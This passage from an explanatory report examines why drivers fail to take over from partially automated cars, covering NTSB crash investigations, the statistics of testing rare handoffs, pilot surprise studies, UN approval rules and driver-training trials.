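Uber could also have noticed, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. More operators probably broke the rules, since managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation.

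The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax regulation of testing. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

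Google employees were also inattentive in an early trial of the company's automated cars, which led Google to give up a design that relied on the driver to take over. The trial suggests that such lapses were not limited to Uber, but Google's decision does not show how often inattention would have led to a failed takeover.

### A Ford owner in San Antonio

The driver in a later crash in San Antonio, Texas, was an ordinary owner of a Ford Mustang Mach-E, not someone paid to watch the road like Uber's operator. He was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, his car was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver.

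The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before impact. The car gave this warning only when he had looked away for at least five seconds. He had a clear line of sight to the Honda from about 12 seconds before impact. Eight seconds before impact, with the Honda about 270 metres ahead, the car warned him again. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, the last time for 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered.

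Shortly before the crash, a woman driving manually had come up behind the Honda and avoided it with a quick lane change. The road was lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided the crash, although the woman described her own escape as narrow.

The Ford's driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB judged that he knew how BlueCruise worked. The agency also noted that drivers do not expect stopped cars on a quiet motorway at night, citing dashcam experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues. Stopped cars are just as rare for people driving by hand, so the rare event relevant to handoffs is the car's failure to respond to one.

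Ford's design made that event hard to anticipate. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control did not slow the car for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the system was not designed to avoid crashes, but did not mention this limit. An owner could see the car slow down for moving traffic hundreds of times and reasonably expect it to slow down for a stopped car. There is no record of how often this driver had seen it do so, or of whether he was counting on it that night.

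Handoffs were not rare for this driver. The car's data show that it switched between manual and automated driving several times on this trip. In the part of the trip for which detailed data survive, the car twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. Like the operator in Tempe, he responded quickly to a prompt and then missed a failure that came without a warning. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that responding to prompts teaches drivers to notice problems without a prompt.

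The monitoring camera triggered a warning only after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, and the timer restarted whenever he looked back for as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away about 96% of the time without ever getting a warning. During the last five seconds before the crash, the system classified this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

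The NTSB gave the probable cause as distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to the driver's overreliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the reason for it is less certain. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which people driving by hand had more collisions after looking inside the car for longer than 1.6 seconds, so distraction can cause such crashes without any automation. Automatic steering also makes long glances easier, whatever the driver expects of the system. Someone steering by hand at 75 mph would travel about 170 metres in five seconds and could easily drift out of the lane.

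The stopped Honda was another cause. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, which may be why he had stopped. A Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still leave the driver to notice a danger unaided.

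Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. This crash is much weaker evidence about rare failures because the driver was drunk, was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and was probably using a phone. She seems to have held the phone between her face and the windscreen, so the camera system recorded her as watching the road. Researchers who use such systems to measure attention could also mistake phone use for watching the road.

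### The missing successful takeovers

Investigators cannot calculate the takeover failure probability, p, from crashes alone, because they do not know how many takeovers succeeded. They do not investigate successful takeovers, such as when a driver looks up, sees a stopped car and steers around it.

Suppose one failed takeover in 20 kills someone, and investigators study one fatal crash in each of two fleets. Drivers in the first fleet failed in 20 of the 200 cases where they needed to take over, or 10%. Drivers in the second failed in 20 of 20,000, or 0.1%. The two crash reports could be almost identical, although drivers in the first fleet were 100 times as likely to fail when they needed to take over.

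The recordings have the same gap, because the Ford's driver-monitoring unit saved its data only after an impact, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. A driver who smoothly avoided a stopped car would leave no such record. Ford also collected continuous data from some cars, including when BlueCruise was on. Researchers could use that data to count handoffs, but as with the fleet-wide counts of interventions, they would still have to determine which were necessary.

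Even the count of failures is incomplete. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the American road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. If a carmaker can take that long to learn of fatal crashes, it probably never hears about many minor ones.

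Researchers also cannot tell from crashes how dangerous inattention is unless they know how common it is on drives without a crash. The Tempe operator looked down for about a third of the time her car was moving. If all operators did the same, about a third of crashes would happen while the operator was looking down, even if looking down did not affect the risk of a crash. The reconstruction of the Tempe crash is evidence that looking down contributed, because it shows that the operator could have seen the pedestrian in time to act.

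Researchers could at least calculate a crash rate if they had a complete count of crashes and miles. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars equipped with Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. This comparison helps assess whether such systems make roads safer, but it can't show whether drivers have become worse at taking over, because crash rates also depend on how often drivers need to take over.

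## Testing takeover when real handoffs are rare

Crash investigators see failed takeovers but few successful ones. Experimenters can count both, but to collect enough data they often have each driver take over several times in an hour or two. These drivers are prepared for the next request, whereas the owner of a very reliable car has to take over after months or years without an unplanned handoff.

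Drivers take over about a second faster the second time than the first, so averaging over many takeovers makes drivers look readier than most owners of automated cars would be. A driver's first takeover is a better guide, but each driver can provide only one such measurement.

### How many drivers a test needs

Suppose that n drivers each face one surprise handoff, and all of them take over safely. The true failure probability, p, could still be above zero. If the drivers' results are independent, the chance that nobody fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

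(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

| Drivers surprised once, with no failures | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than 1% of first takeovers fail requires testing about 300 drivers with no failures. With one failure, the same claim requires 473 drivers, and with two, it requires 628.

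Researchers might try to save money by giving 50 drivers six handoffs each. Only 50 of the 300 observations would be first exposures, so the bound for an unpractised driver would still be about 6%, not the 1% that the formula gives for 300 independent observations. The other 250 would come from drivers who had just practised, and they would not be independent evidence even about practised drivers, since someone who misunderstands the controls may fail every time.

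Testing whether rare handoffs make drivers worse at taking over requires even more drivers, because researchers must compare two groups. If 5% of drivers fail when handoffs are frequent and 10% fail when they are rare, researchers need about 430 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the failure rates are 2% and 4%, they need about 1,140 in each group. By comparison, Volvo's three test-track experiments had 106 drivers in total.

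Waiting for real handoffs is slow. At one handoff per 100,000 automated miles, a study would need 30 million miles to record 300 handoffs. That would take 2,500 owners a year if each drove 12,000 automated miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the same arithmetic to calculate how far driverless cars must travel to prove they are safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. If the cars did have fatal crashes at the 2013 rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die over that distance. Kalra and Paddock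 point out that the cars' performance becomes harder to measure as it improves.

For takeovers, that problem affects estimates of the failure probability per handoff more than estimates of failures per mile. If handoffs become ten times rarer, showing that this probability is below 1% takes 300 million miles instead of 30 million. But showing that takeover failures happen less than once per 10 million miles still takes about 30 million failure-free miles, however rare handoffs are, because each mile counts as a trial. A carmaker could therefore have good evidence that failed takeovers are rare on the road while knowing very little about how ready its drivers are to take over.

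These calculations use only the test results as evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher criticized Kalra and Paddock's work for this, arguing that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so they can already have some confidence in it, and safe miles add to that. The researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence justifies.

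Earlier evidence could also shorten a takeover test. If it were equivalent to 200 successful first exposures, another 100 successes would be enough for the 1% bound. But 200 successes by drivers who had practised that morning are weaker evidence than 200 successful first exposures, and the repeated-takeover experiments do not show how much weaker.

### Pilots who knew what was coming

Aviation offers a direct comparison between expected and unexpected emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about research that Casner, Geven and Williams published in 2013, reports that several airline crews had crashed after failing to use skills they had learned in training. The researchers wanted to know whether such crashes were exceptions or whether the training was at fault.

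*Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal* (Kinney, 2018), a master's thesis on pilots' reactions to emergencies, describes a simulator test of nine captains and nine first officers. The pilots faced an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. They faced each emergency both in the form airlines use for training and in an unfamiliar form that could occur on a real flight.

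The pilots responded correctly and with little variation when the emergencies followed the familiar drill. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and more varied, and some pilots did not recognise what was happening. Casner's team suggested that the pilots had memorised the signs and responses of a particular drill. A test based on that drill would have made them look more ready than they were.

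Kinney objects that the researchers told the pilots they were not assessing personal skill, which may have reduced the pilots' effort. Kinney adds that the other pilot in the cockpit was working with the researchers and acted only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often airline crews fail. The comparison between the two kinds of event is less affected if the conditions were the same for both, although a passive colleague probably does more harm when a pilot is trying to work out what has gone wrong.

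Pilots in a study by Schroeder and colleagues (2014), which Kinney also describes, did much worse in a surprise stall than in training. In training, 73% used the correct procedure at the first attempt in two kinds of stall, and all eventually became proficient. The researchers then told them to expect a task later in the flight, but a strong tailwind caused a stall before they reached it. Only 22% used the correct procedure. The surprise stall also happened in a different situation from the training stalls, so lack of expectation may not explain the whole drop.

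The result also depends on what counts as failure. In another experiment that Kinney reviews, only about three quarters of surprised pilots followed the standard stall recovery, but they recovered without losing much altitude. Similarly, researchers studying takeovers will find far more failures if they count every missed mirror check than if they count only collisions.

Researchers also need to check whether a test startles drivers, surprises them, or both. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) define startle as a fast bodily reflex to something sudden and intense, and surprise as the result of a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. A loud alarm can startle even a driver who expects it, while a subtle automation failure can surprise a driver without startling them. The surprised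 driver then needs time to revise their understanding of the situation. Researchers may therefore learn little about silent failures from an experiment that uses a sudden loud noise. Diarra and colleagues recommend adding physiological measurements to self-reports to help distinguish the two reactions.

Even a well-designed surprise may produce faster responses in a simulator than on the road. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, says that pilots tend to respond faster in simulators, and that a response that takes five to ten seconds there might take twice as long in a real aircraft. This is an expert's estimate for pilots rather than drivers. The short takeover times in California's field tests do not contradict his estimate, because those tests used safety drivers rather than unprepared owners.

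### What approval rules and ratings test

UN Regulation No. 157, the approval rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The version that took effect in January 2023 sets detailed requirements for takeover requests. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists supplements that have since made smaller changes, such as to how cars record aborted lane changes. Further amendments were on the agenda of the UN's vehicle-standards forum in June 2026, according to a Council of the EU document.

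The United Nations regulation requires the car to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control, and to leave enough time for a safe takeover. For a planned handoff, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned handoff, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The request must escalate within four seconds, and the car normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

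The car must also monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a takeover request. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the car cannot confirm that the driver is available, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

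A driver engrossed in a film can pass this availability check by blinking and moving their head. In practice, "available" means roughly that the driver is awake and in position. This is a sensible minimum because it excludes people who could not respond at all, but it does not show that a driver could diagnose an unfamiliar problem.

When the driver does respond, the rule guards against accidental handoffs. The driver must be in control of the steering when the automation turns off, and the switch for turning it off must require something like a double press or a long press. Such a switch can delay drivers who are out of practice, as a similar one did in Pipkorn's test-track study.

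Manufacturers have to demonstrate all this to an official testing body through documents, track tests and drives on public roads. An engineer who knows when the request will come can confirm that the chime sounds and the car stops. But the rules on takeover requests don't require any minimum share of ordinary drivers to take over successfully, whether or not they have practised. The regulation does compare the automation with a "competent and careful human driver", and it offers models of an attentive driver as guidance for what the car should be able to handle.

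The UN's newer rules put more emphasis on evidence from the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them in June 2026. They consist of a UN regulation and a global technical regulation. The technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to test the automation virtually, on tracks and on real roads. Manufacturers must also set out a safety case, which is a full argument that the system is safe, and monitor and report on the cars after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

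The UN regulation, which will be No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027.

UN News describes the new rules as covering fully autonomous driving, but SAE also uses the term "automated driving system" for Level 3. Shortly before the vote, the forum amended the requirements on fallback (what happens when the automation cannot continue), according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a manufacturer relies on the driver as the fallback, its safety case ought to include evidence about drivers who have not taken over for months. Monitoring after sale could eventually provide some of this evidence. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of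 an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Silent failures matter most in Level 2 systems. The UN regulation for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, requires that they not harm road safety or the driver's control of the car. Whether a system meets that requirement when it fails silently depends on the driver, so a proper test needs drivers who do not know that a failure is coming.

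Consumer ratings also mainly assess the car. The ratings of Level 2 safeguards that IIHS introduced in 2024 cover whether the car detects that a driver has looked away or let go of the wheel, how quickly and insistently it reminds them, and whether it slows down if they ignore the reminders. The assisted-driving grades that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, introduced in 2020 cover how well the car assists the driver, keeps the driver engaged and handles a system failure or an unresponsive driver. These ratings encourage useful features. A tester can check an attention reminder by deliberately looking away, but the result does not show how many owners would notice a silent failure after a year without one.

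### An exam for Level 3 drivers

Licensing authorities could test drivers as well as cars. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) asked what such a test should look for. Their participants were eight professional assessors from the Dutch driving-test organisation CBR, who train new examiners.

The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition with a screen that showed the road ahead. They had a steering wheel and pedals that did not control the car. A professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. When the car signalled them to take over, they pressed two buttons on the wheel. They thought aloud throughout.

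The experts received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, four of which had started as non-urgent. They also took over 43 times without a request. Sessions averaged 73 minutes, with a request about every seven minutes. The study therefore shows how experts behave when handoffs are frequent.

Bazilinskyy's team used a language model to identify themes in the transcripts, and then checked the quotations against the recordings. From these themes they propose that examiners should assess whether a candidate:

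- checks the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead immediately after a request
- looks for the reason for the request
- takes over voluntarily when the automation is disrupting traffic
- confirms whether the car or the driver is in control, and uses the switches reliably

The second of these matters especially for rare handoffs, because surprised pilots sometimes failed to recognise the problem. Even the assessors were sometimes puzzled. One took over without knowing why the car had issued the request, and another wondered whether the car had reacted to a motorcyclist.

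The assessors also kept watching the road while the automation was on, although Level 3 does not require it. One attributed this to professional habit, and another admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that exam candidates should still be held to this standard, because drivers should demonstrate basic supervision before they are allowed to stop supervising. The argument is reasonable for a first licence, but a candidate who watches the road throughout an exam has not shown that they can take over after half an hour of looking at a phone, which the system will allow after the exam.

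A Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues accept that it could not show whether someone can stay attentive during long automated drives. It would also be a poor test of how people respond to an unexpected handoff, since candidates expect to be tested. And because the assessors never steered, the study cannot help set a standard for how smoothly or safely candidates should control the car after a handoff. An exam could still identify people who do not understand the controls or never check their mirrors. Passing it would be evidence that a driver was ready on that day, but not that they would still be ready several years later.

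### Ways to study an unpractised takeover

Researchers have five main alternatives to giving each driver many handoffs in one session.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise per person | Every result is a first exposure | Drivers know they are in a study and have just had instructions |
| Long-interval study | Includes forgetting and months of trouble-free driving | It is slow, and people drop out |
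| Fleet monitoring | Covers real owners and many handoffs | It can overlook silent failures that do not end in a crash |
| Driver model | Can simulate millions of handoffs | Its predictions depend on data from prepared drivers |
| Near-miss measures | Near misses are more common than crashes | They may not predict crashes equally well for prepared and unprepared drivers |

Surprising each driver only once is simple, but covering different kinds of failure this way takes many drivers. A test with 300 drivers and a stopped car gives a 1% bound for stopped cars, but not for faded lane markings or a failed sensor. Covering five kinds of failure separately would take 1,500 drivers. A test that lasts an afternoon also cannot recreate a year of ordinary commuting, though researchers can partly hide its purpose, for example by telling people that it concerns comfort. If they do, they must explain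 the deception afterwards and use soft obstacles.

Researchers could randomly assign trained drivers to a week or a year of reliable automation before a single surprise handoff. A difference between the groups would be good evidence about how the time without a handoff affects takeover. To detect a rise in takeover failures from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 drivers in each group, or about 540 if they expected a fifth to drop out. The car's software might also change during the year, as it did in the IIHS study.

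Monitoring a large fleet would capture enough handoffs to measure how often drivers fail to take over. A hundred thousand cars that each cover 12,000 automated miles a year would have 12,000 handoffs a year, even at one per 100,000 miles. If drivers failed 2% of them, the roughly 240 failures would be enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 13%. The United Nations regulation already requires Level 3 cars to carry a recorder that stores interactions between the driver and the automation. But a recorder can log a request and the driver's response far more easily than a hazard that the car never detected. Carmakers also hold the data, so outside researchers need their cooperation or a legal duty to report.

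Because real handoffs are scarce, driver models use assumptions in place of observed events. Suppose drivers have ten seconds to take over, and the logarithms of their takeover times follow a normal distribution. The table shows the share of drivers who would be too late under three sets of invented assumptions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the logarithms.

| Median takeover time | Spread | Share who take longer than ten seconds |
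|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 s | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 3.5 s | 0.5 | 1.8% |

A slightly wider spread more than triples the share of late takeovers, and a one-second delay raises it about sixfold. An experiment with 50 practised drivers cannot reliably distinguish between the first two rows, let alone show which row describes owners after a year without a handoff. Running the model a million times would make the calculation more precise but would not correct a wrong assumption. Models are more useful for comparing designs, such as time budgets of eight and twelve seconds, and for finding which assumptions matter most.

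Near misses give researchers more events to study than crashes do. Russell and colleagues' study of Level 2 cars recorded about 13 near-crashes for each crash. Researchers can also measure how close every driver came to a collision, so even safe takeovers provide some information. But a near miss usually requires the driver to do something at the last moment. Suppose that, over the same number of handoffs, practised drivers have 100 near misses and five crashes, while unpractised drivers have 50 near misses and ten crashes because more of them fail to respond at all. Counting only near misses would make the unpractised drivers look twice as safe, although they crashed twice as often.

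The best method therefore depends on the kind of handoff. For takeover requests, fleet records are the most promising source, because the car can record when it issued the request and how the driver responded. For silent failures, a long-interval study that ends with one surprise on a test track would come closest to an owner's situation. A study with 300 drivers would be large for this field, but far easier to arrange than 30 million miles of driving.

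## Ways to train drivers or reduce the need for takeover

Nobody has yet measured how often owners fail to take over after a year without an unplanned handoff, but carmakers and regulators can act without that figure. They can give drivers more practice, teach them what to check, or warn them earlier. They can also have the car or a remote operator handle the problem instead of the driver.

### Adding practice targets

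Telling people about the low-prevalence effect did little to reduce it in the dashcam experiments. Showing them more targets works better. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that remedy, the researchers interrupted the search with a burst of images in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right. People also raised more false alarms.

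*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* repeated the test with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra practice displays. Students found more of the rare targets with the extra displays, whether these came in one burst or were scattered through the task. This time false alarms stayed below about 2% in every condition. The students took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display contained no target.

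The benefit of practice depended on how closely it resembled the real task. When people searched for two letters, practice helped most with the letter that appeared more often during practice. If the same is true of driving, practice at spotting stopped cars may do little to help a driver notice that the car is following an old lane marking.

In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) report a less encouraging result from a task closer to driving. People continuously watched fading discs for one that stayed faint too long, and some also had to respond to occasional red flashes. The extra task narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. The flashes looked nothing like the targets, which may be why they didn't help.

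Airports already insert false targets into baggage screeners' real work through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the false target learns immediately that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

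In a study at one airport, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats, but they may not detect real ones at the same rate. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of the weapons. The study also had no comparison group without projected threats, so it does not show how much projecting threats improves detection. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each scan.

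### Practice takeover requests

Bainbridge considered giving operators more events to respond to, but warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Threat image projection avoids this problem because a fictional gun makes the bag look dangerous without making the X-ray machine look faulty. But a car that drifted out of its lane to test the driver would look faulty, and would also be dangerous.

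A practice takeover request is a more realistic option. On an empty, straight road, the car would prompt the driver to take over and steer for a few minutes. If the driver did not respond, the automation could keep driving because it would still be working normally.

Keeping the automation ready during practice handoffs matters because they would be far more common than real ones. The hypothetical car C has 10 unplanned handoffs per million miles, and drivers fail 10% of them. If one practice request every 1,000 miles reduced that share to 2%, drivers would fail 0.8 fewer real handoffs per million miles but would go through 1,000 practice handoffs. If failing a practice handoff were as harmful as failing a real one, the practice would do more harm than good unless drivers failed fewer than one in 1,250 practice handoffs.

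Drivers might also stop taking the requests seriously. At 12,000 automated miles a year, an owner of car C would get about 100 practice requests for every real one. If the car announced afterwards that most requests had been tests, the owner might finish a text message before responding to the next. It would help if the car handed over control every time, because the driver would have to drive even when the request was a test. But the University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* warns that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress.

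Carmakers do not seem to have tried regular practice takeover requests in owners' cars. The closest experiment is probably a test-track study described in *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, published by the German testing company DEKRA. It recruited 49 people who believed the car was driving itself, although a safety driver was controlling it with a joystick. After several uneventful laps, some participants experienced a "false alarm" with no apparent cause. One false alarm cannot show whether monthly practice would keep drivers ready, or how soon it would become a nuisance.

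Even a successful programme would give drivers little practice at noticing a silent failure.

### Manual driving and refresher training

A simpler way to keep skills in use is to switch the automation off regularly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators wanted to do so anyway. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge noted that a skilled operator is reassured by knowing they can take over if necessary.

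Scheduled manual driving gives up some of the safety that automation provides. At the earlier invented rates of two crashes per million miles by hand and one with the automation on, driving 600 of 12,000 annual miles by hand would add 0.0006 crashes a year. The driver of car C has 0.12 unplanned handoffs a year, so if the manual driving cut the chance of a failed takeover from 10% to 5%, it would prevent 0.006 failures a year. The driver would be safer overall only if more than one in ten of the prevented failures would have ended in a crash.

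The assumed benefit may also be overestimated. Ordinary driving exercises steering and braking, but pilots lost procedural and diagnostic skills more than hand control. An extra 600 uneventful miles of manual driving would do little to teach someone to work out why a sensor has failed.

Airlines have struggled with the same problem, even though they employ their pilots and own simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions were suitable, but did not require a set number of hours.

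Bainbridge recommended simulator training when manual control during normal work was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. A phone app might explain to drivers what happens when lane markings run out, but it could not teach them how hard to turn the wheel at 130 km/h.

Training every driver in a realistic simulator would be expensive. Britain has about 40 million licence holders. If each needed one hour a year, and each simulator ran for 2,000 hours a year, the country would need 20,000 simulators. Training only the owners of Level 3 cars would be far cheaper, at least while such cars are rare.

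Engineers cannot simulate a fault they have not thought of, and even when they can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it happens. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can use rare events that are unfamiliar to the trainees, so that trainees practise working out what is happening from the information they have.

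Casner, Geven and Williams found that pilots handled familiar drills well but struggled when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. Similarly, a refresher course that always uses the same problem, such as two crashed cars in the lane, could prepare drivers for that problem but not for others. A better course would vary the problem and teach a routine that works in most cases, such as holding the lane, slowing gently if the traffic behind allows it, and looking for the cause before changing lanes.

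This kind of routine could gain the driver some time. Bainbridge thought operators could use heavily practised responses to stabilise a process while they worked out what was wrong, provided they practised often on a realistic simulator. Many silent failures on the road develop within a few seconds, though, and she considered this approach unsuitable for failures that fast, which need a reliable automatic response.

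### Teaching drivers to check before they take over

The best-documented training trial for Level 3 drivers comes from the Nottingham team that ran the week of simulated commuting. In that study, drivers had become better at steering after a handoff without becoming more careful about looking around. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, therefore taught a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover":

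- **Check** yourself, then look for hazards and check all the mirrors and the blind spot.
- **Assess** your position, the road, the situation and what you need to do next.
- **Take over** the controls.

The team divided 24 drivers into two groups. One group worked through a narrated, interactive presentation that explained Level 3 automation and the CHAT routine. It included a bird's-eye view of a handoff, in which trainees looked for the relevant vehicles before these were pointed out in an expert commentary. The other group read a user manual based on one for a car already on sale.

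Each driver then spent about ten minutes in automated driving, free to use a phone or read. The car gave 60 seconds' notice to prepare to drive. Another car was following too closely. After taking over, the driver had to change lanes to leave the dual carriageway.

| Average or count | CHAT group | User-manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving and the handoff | 47 | 16.8 |
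| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before the driver stopped the other activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed the car close behind | 10 of 11 | 3 (about a quarter) |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

These are large differences for a short presentation. Drivers who had read the manual also came to trust the automation more during the drive, while those who had learned CHAT did not. The CHAT group felt more time pressure, which is a reasonable trade-off for checking more.

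Shaw and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups controlled the car. They suggest this was because the handoff was fairly ordinary, the training did not cover steering, and drivers took part only once. The lack of a difference is also a reason for caution, because most of the measured benefits were things the course had told people to do. Noticing the car behind is the best evidence that the checks were useful, though drivers could find that hazard by following the routine.

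Besides the mnemonic, the two courses also differed in format. A narrated presentation with exercises may be more engaging than a manual, so a good presentation without CHAT might have worked as well. Drivers had a minute's notice before a planned handoff, which gave them time to go through every step, but they would not have that time in a silent failure.

Most importantly, the trial did not measure how much drivers remembered later, which Shaw and colleagues left to future research. The routine is meant to become automatic with repetition, like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that British learners practise, but an owner whose car rarely hands over control might not use it often enough for that. Planned exits could provide the repetition if drivers went through the checks every time.

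Shaw's team drew on a proposal by Casner and Hutchins (2019), who want drivers to decide in advance why they use automation, when they should use it and how to behave while it is on. Casner and Hutchins also proposed minimum training standards covering three subjects:

- **The automation:** what each function does, how to tell whether it is on, and what can disable it, such as mud on a radar sensor.
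- **The driver:** how attention fades after 15 to 20 minutes, and how people overestimate their ability to take over.
- **The changed task:** who is responsible, and when it is unwise to use the automation, such as when drowsy.

Casner and Hutchins base their argument on aviation. In the United States, airline crash rates stayed level while advanced autopilots spread to about half of the fleet, and fell only after airlines began teaching pilots how people and automation work together. The timing fits, but many other things changed in aviation during those years, and the graph of crash rates cannot separate their effects from those of the training. Casner and Hutchins also concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has not worked well in the past.

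They also cite two studies in which simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how people viewed and used automation. But they do not say how long the effects lasted, and using automation sensibly differs from handling a surprise takeover. No study considered here taught drivers to take over and then tested them after a year without an unplanned handoff.

Even a proven training course would be difficult to deliver to existing drivers. The RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)* suggests training owners through the car's dashboard screen. This would also reach people who rent or borrow a car, if carmakers made them complete the training before the automation would switch on.

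### Earlier prompts and longer time budgets

A car can also help its driver prepare for a handoff that may not happen. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, tested monitoring requests, which ask the driver to watch the road without taking control. In a simulator, 41 drivers approached zebra crossings. In one condition, they received a monitoring request 12 seconds before the crossing. If pedestrians crossed, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. In the other condition, drivers received only the takeover request.

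The monitoring requests made drivers look at the road, and the drivers then took over better. They also reported less workload and more trust. The experiment did not test a takeover request given 12 seconds ahead, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra warning alone.

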